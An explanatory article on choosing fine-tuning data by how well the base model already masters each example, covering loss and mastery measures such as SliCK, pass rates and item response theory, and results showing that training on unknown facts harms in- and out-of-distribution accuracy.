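# Selecting fine-tuning data by what the base model already masters, and its effect on out-of-distribution accuracy

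## Supervised fine-tuning, data selection and distribution shift

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer takes a language model that has learned to continue text from a very large collection of documents and trains it further on prompts paired with the answers it should give. The prompts may be factual questions, mathematics problems or pictures with a question attached. Developers often have more of these pairs than they need. Before fine-tuning, the model answers some of the prompts correctly every time, some occasionally and some never. A developer can therefore sort the examples by how well the model already handles them and train on only some of them.

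Proposals for which part of the data to keep contradict each other. Selection also needs to be judged on more than the trained task, because people use fine-tuned models on questions that look different from the training data. Selection might raise accuracy on those questions, or it might only reduce the harm that fine-tuning does there. The second result is much weaker and is easy to mistake for the first.

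The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, uses the prompt "What is the capital of France?" to illustrate what SFT does. A model that has only been pretrained may continue with more questions, about Germany and then Italy, since a list of questions is one plausible continuation. After SFT, it replies that the capital is Paris. In studies of data selection, the "base model" is the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it has already been fine-tuned in earlier rounds.

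### The loss, token by token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. SFT adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the tokens of the reference answer become more probable. Suppose the reference answer has T tokens. Write p₁ for the probability that the model gives to the first of them, p₂ for the second and so on, each time given the prompt and the answer tokens that come before. The loss is

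$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T}{T}$$

The logarithm is natural. The loss is zero when the model gives every reference token a probability of 1, and it grows as any of those probabilities shrinks. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses the same function. The RLHF Book explains that in SFT, unlike in pretraining, developers mask out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

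Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer "It is Canberra." With invented probabilities, the calculation runs as follows.

| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The last column adds up to 3.14, and dividing by four tokens gives a loss of 0.79. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. Here it is about 2.2, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 2.2 tokens at each position. If training raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.60 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the loss drops to 0.34 and the perplexity to 1.4.

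Nearly three quarters of the original loss came from "Canberra", the one token that carries the fact. That token would count for less in a longer answer. If the reference answer had eight tokens, with "Canberra" still at 0.10 and the other seven at 0.90, the loss would be only 0.38, although the model would be no more likely to name the right city. A low loss therefore means that the model assigned a high probability to the reference wording, which is related to getting the answer right but not the same.

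Papers differ on whether to divide the loss by the answer length T. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides by length, as above. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sums the loss over tokens without dividing, which gives long answers more weight than short ones.

During training, an optimiser repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers their loss. A token's influence on this adjustment depends on its current probability p. The model computes p from a raw score for the token, and the slope of the token's loss with respect to that score is p − 1. The slope has a magnitude of 0.90 for "Canberra", which has probability 0.10, but only 0.10 for "is", which has probability 0.90. An example made up of likely tokens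 therefore barely changes the model, so training on it seems wasteful. An example full of unlikely tokens changes the model much more, but some of that change may affect behaviour unrelated to the example.

Researchers usually measure the size of such changes with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

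The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on which one comes first. If a base model gives two candidate tokens 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 with the base model first and 0.37 with the fine-tuned model first. Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that minimising the summed SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the training answers to the model's distribution, because the two quantities differ only by a term that the model's parameters do not affect.

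Reinforcement learning (RL) is the other main way to train a model at this stage. The model generates answers, a reward function scores them (for example, 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one), and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Many versions subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen reference copy, which discourages drift. SFT learns from a fixed dataset, whereas RL learns from the model's own samples (Lambert, *Lecture 10*). An SFT dataset can therefore include answers that the model would almost never have produced, while RL can reinforce only answers that the model samples.

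### Selecting, reweighting and ordering

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats selection, reweighting and curricula as ways of dividing a training budget among a pool of examples. Each example has a probability of appearing in the next batch, and the probabilities sum to 1. Selection gives the retained examples equal probabilities and all the others zero. Reweighting allows any set of probabilities. A curriculum changes the probabilities on a schedule during training.

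Suppose a pool has four examples, A to D. A selection rule that drops B and D gives A and C half the training weight each. A reweighting rule might give A and C weights of 0.4 each and B and D 0.1 each, so all four stay in training but A and C have more influence. A curriculum might use A and B in the first half of training and C and D in the second. Each example then gets the same total exposure as in ordinary training, and only the order differs.

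According to Xu and colleagues, a curriculum requires only control over timing, though people tend to associate the word with a progression from easy to hard. Some of the schedules they review favour uncertain or middling examples. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists selecting, reweighting and re-ordering as separate operations. Reweighting can also apply within a single answer, by giving some tokens more influence than others. A scheme that favours already likely tokens has some of the effect of a difficulty filter without discarding any example.

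Methods often combine these operations. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) first selects examples and then weights them. EDCO, a method in the survey by Xu and colleagues, re-ranks the pool at intervals and trains next on the top-ranked examples, so it is both a selection method and a curriculum. If such a method does well, further tests are needed to find out which operation was responsible. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a work on pretraining, tests the effect of order by taking the examples that an ordered run used up to its best point, shuffling them and training again. Both runs use the same examples, so a reliable difference between them comes from the order.

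### Four kinds of distribution shift

The usual test of a fine-tuned model is in-distribution (ID), meaning it uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) makes the distinction precise by splitting a dataset's distribution into p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y | x), which answers go with a given input. A test is ID if both match the training data and OOD if either differs. When only p(x) changes, the right answer to each prompt stays the same, so a model that has learned the task properly should cope. A change in p(y | x) is harder to handle. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion and then became slang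 for something positive.

Hardly anything is reliably new to a language model, which complicates the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that the definition is less clear-cut in language than elsewhere in machine learning, partly because natural language has no agreed distribution to deviate from. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) creates a clean case in a toy setting by training a model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then testing it on stories with errors inserted. For a large pretrained model, the practical solution is to define OOD relative to the fine-tuning data. An OOD test can then cover something the base model already does well, and fine-tuning can make the model worse at it.

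Four kinds of shift come up in work on data selection, and they make different demands.

The mildest distribution shift is a new topic in the same format. Hupkes and colleagues cite work in which a model learns to classify reviews of certain products as positive or negative, then has to classify reviews of products released later. The instruction and the possible answers stay the same.

A new style or domain also changes how the input looks. Lu and colleagues fine-tune models to name the object in a photograph, using 100 categories from ImageNet, and then test them on ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions of objects. A rendition may have the same label as a photograph but share little of its texture or colour.

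A third kind of distribution shift is toward harder problems. Liu and colleagues generate school-style arithmetic problems whose difficulty is the number of operations needed to solve them. They fine-tune a model on problems with six operations, then test it on problems with two to twenty. They call the shortfall caused by this mismatch the extrapolation gap and distinguish it from the generalization gap, the shortfall on new problems from the training distribution.

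The fourth case is an unrelated task, such as writing a short Python program after fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions. A drop in accuracy on such a task is forgetting, the loss of an ability that the base model had. Since the training data teach little or no programming, a selection rule would normally, at best, preserve the base model's programming ability.

Some tests don't fit neatly into one category. Lambert describes a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. If the prompt states the rule, this is a change of input that a model can handle by reading carefully. If the prompt doesn't state it, the same four cards now have a different correct answer, which no model could work out from the prompt. A bare claim that a method "improves OOD accuracy" could refer to any of these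 situations, and success on product reviews is poor evidence of success on twenty-step arithmetic.

### Three comparisons

The same statement is also incomplete without the baseline that the selected subset outperformed. Comparing the resulting model with the base model shows whether fine-tuning helped or hurt on that test. A comparison with a model trained on all the data shows whether leaving examples out helped, and a comparison with an equal-size random control, meaning a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, shows whether it mattered which examples were left out.

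Studies report different comparisons. Liu and colleagues plot some results as gains over the base model and others as differences from full-data SFT. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares five difficulty-based selection rules with random selection across a range of subset sizes. The similarly named *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) compares full-data training with random subsets and its own selected subsets, each containing 10% or 20% of the data.

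Invented scores show how much hangs on the choice.

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55 | 60 |
| SFT on all the data | 80 | 48 |
| SFT on a random half | 76 | 54 |
| SFT on a selected half | 77 | 57 |

Training on the selected half beats training on the full data by 9 points on the OOD test, but leaves the model 3 points below its accuracy before fine-tuning. Selection therefore limited the damage from fine-tuning without producing a gain, though one could still truthfully write in an abstract that it "substantially improves out-of-distribution accuracy". Training on a random half beats full-data training by 6 points, so most of the 9-point advantage came from using less data, and only 3 points are left for the selection rule. On a test of a few hundred questions, a 3-point difference could easily be luck, especially with a single random draw as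 the control.

The selected half is still a better choice than the full dataset for someone who needs the 22-point ID gain. If the OOD test matters most, not fine-tuning the model is better than either.

A base model can score badly because it does not answer in the expected form, like the model that responded to a question about France with a question about Germany, and then almost any fine-tuning appears to add knowledge. This is less of a problem for Lu and colleagues, whose baseline had already been trained for one pass on 400 randomly chosen examples that they excluded from all later training. In comparisons with full-data training, a model trained on a subset may stay closer to the base model just because its training was shorter, since one pass over half the examples means half as many updates. When Lu and colleagues compare easy, medium and hard examples, they cut the groups to the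 same size and train on each for 100 steps, so training length cannot explain any difference among the three.

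## How a model's mastery of a training example is measured

Lu and colleagues compare easy, medium and hard examples, grouped by how many of eight sampled answers are correct. Other researchers draw 64 or 210 answers, compute the probability of the reference answer without generating anything, or rank examples by how well thousands of other models did on them. Researchers call all of these scores "difficulty" or "mastery", but the same example can be easy on one and hard on another.

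### Counting correct answers

The most direct way to measure mastery is to ask the model the same question many times. Its answers vary because it usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the token's probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the more likely tokens. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token.

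Temperature also changes the pass rate. Suppose the right answer is a single token with probability 0.2 and the only alternative has probability 0.8. The pass rate is 20% at temperature 1, 18% at 0.9, 12% at 0.7 and 6% at 0.5. The schemes below use different temperatures, so their pass rates aren't strictly comparable.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced SliCK, a scheme for measuring a model's mastery of factual questions. Their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, was not trained to follow instructions, so each prompt began with four solved questions of the same type to show the expected form of answer. Because the choice of solved questions affects the reply, they used ten different sets of four. For each set they took one greedy answer and 16 answers at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 per question. An answer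 counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
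| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

In Gekhman and colleagues' pool of questions, 24% are HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. Sorting the pool took more than 15 million model calls. This seems to have identified questions the model couldn't answer, since after fine-tuning on other facts it got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. Its accuracy on Unknown questions was higher when the sorting used fewer than ten sets of solved questions. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, which shows the model a proposed answer and takes the probability it gives to "True". When both methods labelled the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of those labelled by the second method.

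Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, object to solved questions in the prompt because results are sensitive to which ones it contains. (SliCK's ten sets already meet part of this objection.) They write 21 unfinished sentences for each type of fact instead. For the fact that Painblanc is in France, these include "Painblanc is located in" and "The country where Painblanc is found is". The base model completes each sentence ten times at temperature 0.7, with up to 32 tokens each time, and a completion counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. The mastery score is the share of correct completions:

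$$R = \frac{1}{21 \times 10}\sum_{i=1}^{21}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}[\text{completion } j \text{ of sentence } i \text{ contains the answer}]$$

Tier 0 contains examples with R = 0. The other four tiers divide the remaining range at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and each boundary value belongs to the lower tier. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure but adds a table of synonyms, so that "USA" counts as a match for "United States of America".

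Any matching rule misjudges some answers. The synonym table accepts "Korea" for South Korea, so, applied literally, it would also accept a completion that names North Korea. Exact matching can reject correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the reference, and four were more or less specific than the reference.

A fact's mastery tier also depends on the model, so a developer who changes base models has to sort the data again. Ye and colleagues sorted the same 75,944 training facts for several of Meta's open models. Tier 0 contained 30% of the facts for LLaMA-2-7B, 24% for the newer LLaMA-3-8B and 16% for the much larger LLaMA-3-70B.

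Selecting by mastery can also mean selecting by topic. In the training pool of Gekhman and colleagues, 56% of the questions about which country a place is in are HighlyKnown, compared with only 5% of the questions about where a person was born. Someone who kept only the HighlyKnown questions would mostly be training on geography, and might mistake an effect of topic for an effect of mastery. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this when they compare categories by taking the same number of examples of each question type from every category.

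For the image tasks, Lu and colleagues draw eight answers per example at temperature 0.9. An example is easy if all eight are correct, hard if none are, and medium otherwise. They took the rule from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled answer with the others for the same prompt. If r is the answer's reward, GRPO's training signal for it is

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards} + \delta}$$

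where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the signal is zero. Medium examples are therefore the ones from which GRPO would learn. That gives the rule a clear rationale, but a single answer out of eight is enough to change the label.

*Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the model's pass rate over 64 answers to each mathematics problem, checking only the final number. A problem is hard if its pass rate is below 0.25, simple if it is 0.75 or higher, and medium otherwise. The hard group can therefore include a problem that the model solved in 15 of 64 attempts.

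### One question under four schemes

Suppose a question has a true pass rate of 0.2 under each scheme's own settings, and the sampled answers are independent.

| Scheme | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 8 answers | Medium (83%) or hard (17%) |
| He and colleagues, 64 answers | Hard (80%) or medium (20%) |
| Ye and colleagues, 210 completions | Tier 1 (96%) or tier 2 (4%) |
| Gekhman and colleagues, 170 answers | HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown |

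If the model answers an example correctly with probability 0.2, the chance that eight answers all fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With 64 answers it is 0.8⁶⁴, less than one in a million. The 64-answer label is still unstable, because 0.2 is close to the cut-off at 0.25 and 16 correct answers are enough to cross it. More samples reduce this problem, but some examples in any large dataset will still be close to a cut-off.

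SliCK's label for this question depends on how probability is divided among the wrong answers, which the pass rate doesn't capture. Suppose the answers are single tokens, and that under all ten prompts the right one has probability 0.2 while eight wrong ones have 0.1 each. Greedy decoding then always gives the right answer, so the question is HighlyKnown, although 80% of sampled answers are wrong. If one wrong answer has probability 0.8 instead, greedy decoding always gives that answer, and the question is WeaklyKnown because at least one of the 160 sampled answers is almost certain to be right. If the right answer is the most probable under only some of the prompts, the question is MaybeKnown.

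Lu and colleagues would most likely call this question medium, while He and colleagues would most likely call it hard, even if both groups used the same model. Before comparing their findings about hard data, readers need to check which pass rates each group calls hard.

The all-fail group in an eight-answer scheme can also include questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. At any pass rate up to about 0.31, the model has at least a 5% chance of failing all eight attempts. With 64 attempts, that limit falls to about 0.05. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions, suppose the model can never answer 500 and answers the other 500 with a pass rate of 0.2. An eight-answer filter would label about 584 questions hard, and a developer who discarded them would lose about 84 that the model sometimes gets right.

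The reason to use fewer samples is to save compute. For about 10,000 images, sampling eight answers each takes roughly 80,000 generations, while sampling 64 each takes 640,000. The difference matters more in mathematics, where an answer can run to hundreds of tokens, than for factual questions, where it is often one or two words.

### Scores based on probability

A cheaper option is to compute the loss on the reference answer, since the model processes the text once and generates nothing. One can report the result as a loss, as a perplexity or as a length-normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

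$$s = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$$

For the answer "It is Canberra." in the previous section, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is (0.60 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.80)^(1/4), or 0.46. It equals 1 divided by the perplexity, so all three measures rank examples in the same order. Without the root, long answers would nearly always score lower than short ones.

He et al. apply the same calculation to single reasoning steps. They split a solution written by a stronger model into steps and compute the smaller model's average loss on each, given the question and the earlier steps. They use the pass rate to find hard problems, then the step loss to find the parts of a solution that are unlikely under the smaller model.

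Other scores require training. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) train a classifier on the whole dataset and record the probability it gives to the correct label after each pass through the data (an epoch). *Confidence* is the average of these probabilities, *variability* is their standard deviation, and *correctness* is the share of epochs after which the classifier picks the correct label. They call examples with high confidence and low variability easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability hard to learn, and those with high variability ambiguous.

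A language model's answer is a sequence and not one of a few labels, so *Rethinking Data Selection* replaces the label's probability with the length-normalised likelihood. If sₑ is its value after epoch e, then over E epochs

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} s_e \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(s_e-\mu)^2}$$

where μ is confidence and σ is variability. An answer with likelihoods of 0.46, 0.70 and 0.82 after three epochs has a confidence of 0.66 and a variability of 0.15.

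These two scores don't measure the base model's mastery, because the model has already trained on the example when the first value is recorded. A completely new fact that the model learned within one epoch would get high confidence. Variability also doesn't depend on the order of the values. A likelihood that climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 has the same variability as one that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.1, though only the second looks unstable. The scores are fairly repeatable. When Swayamdipta and colleagues tested them on one dataset, runs from different random starting points gave average correlations of at least 0.75. But the scores require a full training run on all the data before any selection, so they are unsuitable if the goal is to save computing.

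Pointwise V-usable information (PVI), which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta introduced in 2022, measures how much the prompt helps. It takes two fine-tuned copies of the base model, one trained on prompts with their answers and the other trained on the same answers with every prompt left empty. For prompt x and answer y,

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 p_{\text{prompt}}(y \mid x) - \log_2 p_{\text{empty}}(y)$$

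PVI is measured in bits, and a low value marks a difficult example. If the answer "Canberra" has probability 0.40 with the question and 0.01 without it, its PVI is 5.3 bits. If the answer "yes" has probability 0.60 with the question and 0.50 without it, its PVI is only 0.26 bits, even though "yes" is the more likely answer. PVI can therefore identify answers that are likely only because they are common in the dataset, but it requires two training runs.

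*Rethinking Data Selection* also tests variance of gradients (VoG), a score based on the gradient of the answer tokens' logits with respect to the prompt's embeddings. An example counts as difficult if this gradient keeps changing during training.

### Difficulty across many models

Educational testers face a similar problem, since a question's difficulty has to be separated from the ability of the students who happened to take the test. They use item response theory, and Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, apply it with language models as the students. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, question i has a difficulty βᵢ and model j has an ability θⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is

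$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 0.5. A pass rate of 0.2 corresponds to a question whose difficulty is 1.39 units above the model's ability. A fitting procedure estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers.

Kordi and colleagues took their table from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results, with over 4,000 models for each of six benchmarks. The difficulty ranking of the questions hardly depends on which models they include. Rankings fitted to random subsets with as few as a quarter of the models correlated at 0.998 or higher with the full ranking. Newer models from outside the table also did worse on the questions with higher estimated difficulty. More elaborate versions of the theory gave odd results, and one placed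 questions that no model had solved near the middle of the scale.

The Rasch model assumes a single order of difficulty for all models, so it can't represent a case where anatomy questions are easier than arithmetic for a medical model but harder for another model. When every model has answered every question, the Rasch order is the same as the order by the share of models that answered correctly. The scores are good for describing a benchmark, but they don't show which examples a particular base model has mastered. They also take little compute only where the results already exist, because scoring a new training set would require running many models on it.

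### Human estimates of difficulty

The available labels often describe how hard an example is for people, using measures such as school grade, expert ratings, the number of steps in a solution or the solution's length. Kordi and colleagues compare such measures with their model-based scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

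| Benchmark | Human or surface measure | Correlation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | Answer length | −0.28 |

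The first three rows show the strongest positive correlations, and most of the others are between −0.3 and 0.3. School grade and expert ratings show little relation to model difficulty. Some of this weakness may come from the data. The MATH set includes only the benchmark's top difficulty level, and a narrow range of problems tends to weaken correlations. MMLU-Pro's grade labels distinguish only high school from college. Still, a proxy that works on one benchmark but correlates in the wrong direction on another is risky for selecting data. Counting steps looks most defensible for simple arithmetic, which is how Liu and colleagues use it.

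A question's difficulty for models can differ from the level people assign it. One high-school question in MMLU-Pro asks for the smallest poll that gives a 2.5% margin of error with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives 1,536.64, so the answer is 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the options. The question is in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. The easiest tenth of another benchmark includes a question that its writers rated as postgraduate level, about the distinctive feature of "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering". One of the options mentions short, intense plasma pulses, which the name more or less describes.

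### Failed questions, unlikely wording and wrong references

An example can get a low mastery score because the model cannot answer the question, because it can answer but gives the reference wording a low probability, or because the reference answer is wrong. These problems affect pass rates and losses differently.

A model can fail a question even when the reference answer has a low loss, because one decisive token has little effect on the average loss of a long answer, as with "Canberra" earlier. Take a solution of 200 tokens in which 199 have probability 0.98 and one, the start of the decisive idea, has probability 0.001. The loss is only 0.055, which suggests near-perfect mastery, but when the model writes its own solution, it will take that step only about once in a thousand attempts. If the decisive token belongs to a step of ten tokens, the loss for that step alone is 0.71, so the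 problem would show up in the step-level score.

Failing a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. SliCK classified "Where is Benedict located?" as Unknown after answers that included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Several American states have a place called Benedict, and the question doesn't specify which one. The reference answer, Hubbard County, is in Minnesota, but exact matching would have rejected "Minnesota" as well.

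In the opposite case, the model always answers correctly but words its answer differently from the reference. If it always replies "Canberra" and the reference reads "The seat of the Commonwealth government is Canberra", the pass rate can be 100% while the loss is high. A loss-based filter would remove this example as too hard, when rewording the reference answer might have been enough. The written solutions in MATH may be a real instance. Every model that Kordi and colleagues trained on those solutions became less accurate, and they replaced many of the solutions with correct ones sampled from language models.

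A wrong reference answer can make an easy question look impossible, since a model that answers correctly every time gets a pass rate of zero. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence reveals such errors. They reversed 1% of the labels in one dataset, retrained the classifier and found that its confidence in the reversed examples dropped. They then built an error detector from confidence alone and ran it on SNLI, a dataset of about 500,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first. The detector flagged about 15,000 pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample and found that 76% of the flagged examples in it were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

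However, most difficult examples may have correct reference answers. In the hardest tenth of GSM8K, Kordi and colleagues found five wrong reference answers, less than 4% of the group. A reference may be wrong when nearly all of a model's sampled answers agree with one another but disagree with the reference, though a misconception shared across the samples produces the same pattern. Some errors leave no sign. If the reference gave Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that made the same mistake would get a perfect pass rate.

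## Mastery tiers in factual question answering

Factual questions suit experiments on mastery because most facts are independent of one another. Learning where one person was born gives a model no information about who founded a company. If training on birthplaces changes a model's accuracy on founders, the change must come from how well the model retrieves facts it had already stored, or from damage to those facts. Some researchers vary the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size, and others train on a single mastery tier at a time.

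### Raising the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues drew their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset with 24 question types, each built on one relation, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author. They picked 12 relations at random for training. They dropped five of the other 12 for being too similar to the training relations (place of death, for instance, is related to place of birth) and used the remaining seven as an OOD test. These seven cover who owns, founded, created, performed, produced or wrote something, and what language it was written in. The test questions differ from the training questions only in topic, which is the mildest kind of distribution shift.

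Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of relations, but the share of Unknown examples varied. Gekhman and colleagues pooled the other three SliCK categories as "Known". They ran each fine-tuning for 50 epochs, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. They also recorded the score at the epoch when the model did best on held-out ID questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth. Early stopping would keep the model from that epoch.

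Accuracy fell on both tests as the share of Unknown examples rose, at every training length. The largest drop was about 14 points on the ID test and 6 points on the OOD test. Because the training sets had a fixed size, each added Unknown example displaced a Known one, so the drop could reflect a shortage of useful examples. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the Unknown examples from each mixed set and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, deleting them made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the smaller, Known-only sets did much better, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples deleted. The OOD results showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

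The harm comes late because the model learns unknown facts slowly. At the early-stopping point it had fitted most of the Known examples, meaning that it answered them correctly, but only a small part of the Unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear regression on the results after each epoch:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{known}}\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} + \beta_{\text{unknown}}\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

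Here N is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are of the Known and Unknown training examples the model has fitted so far.

| Test | β₀ | β for Known | β for Unknown | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, 12 relations | 36.9 | +7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| OOD, 7 relations | 36.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

In a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, a model might have fitted 90% of the Known half and 10% of the Unknown half at the early-stopping point. The fitted Known and Unknown examples would then make up 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole set, and the predicted OOD accuracy would be 36.2 + 3.2 × 0.45 − 3.0 × 0.05, or 37.5%. Once the model has fitted everything, both fractions are 0.5 and the prediction is 36.3%, a drop of 1.2 points. The same calculation for the ID test gives a drop from 39.8% to 36.4%, nearly three times as large.

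The regression predicts 39.4% on the OOD test for a model that has fitted a wholly Known set and 33.2% for one that has fitted a wholly Unknown set. The 6.2-point gap is about the size of the largest observed drop. These comparisons are all between fine-tuned models. The intercept of 36.2 is an extrapolation to a model that has fitted none of its training data, and it shouldn't be read as the base model's score. The experiment shows that leaving out unknown facts avoids a loss, provided that training would otherwise have gone on long enough to cause one.

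### Why other questions suffer

Learning the location of an obscure township can make a model worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model picks up a general habit of giving answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against others in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

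They first reproduced the effect on newer models, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and measured accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts. The smallest model's accuracy rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, its final accuracy was 96%. The held-out facts belong to the same relations as the training facts, so this replicates only the in-distribution result.

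Kaplan and colleagues next made up facts about entities that don't exist, giving some plausible names, such as a town called Bergadena, and others random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. The plausible names caused forgetting that grew with the number of facts, while the random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million facts. A habit of unsupported answering should develop in both cases, so it would not explain the difference. They conclude that a new fact mainly disturbs stored facts with similar internal representations. This might also account for the smaller OOD drop in the 2024 experiment, if companies and books have less in common with the training entities than other places and people do.

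If interference is the cause, there are remedies besides discarding unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts. They also tried penalizing KL divergence from a copy of the model trained for one epoch on known facts. The model then learned nearly as many new facts as in ordinary SFT and lost only about 2 points of accuracy on held-out facts. A developer who needs the new facts can therefore keep them in the training set.

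Adding known facts to unknown ones is less dependable. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev et al., 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. With 10 new facts, the paper's index of facts that fell to a lower mastery category was 0.245. Adding ten HighlyKnown facts for each new one cut the index to 0.158. With 50 new facts, the same ratio raised it slightly, from 0.148 to 0.160.

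### One SliCK category at a time

To see which Known examples help most, Gekhman and colleagues trained on 6,142 examples from a single category. Their control was a random "natural" set of the same size, with the four categories in the same proportions as in the whole pool.

| Training set | ID accuracy, early stopping | ID accuracy, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
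| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

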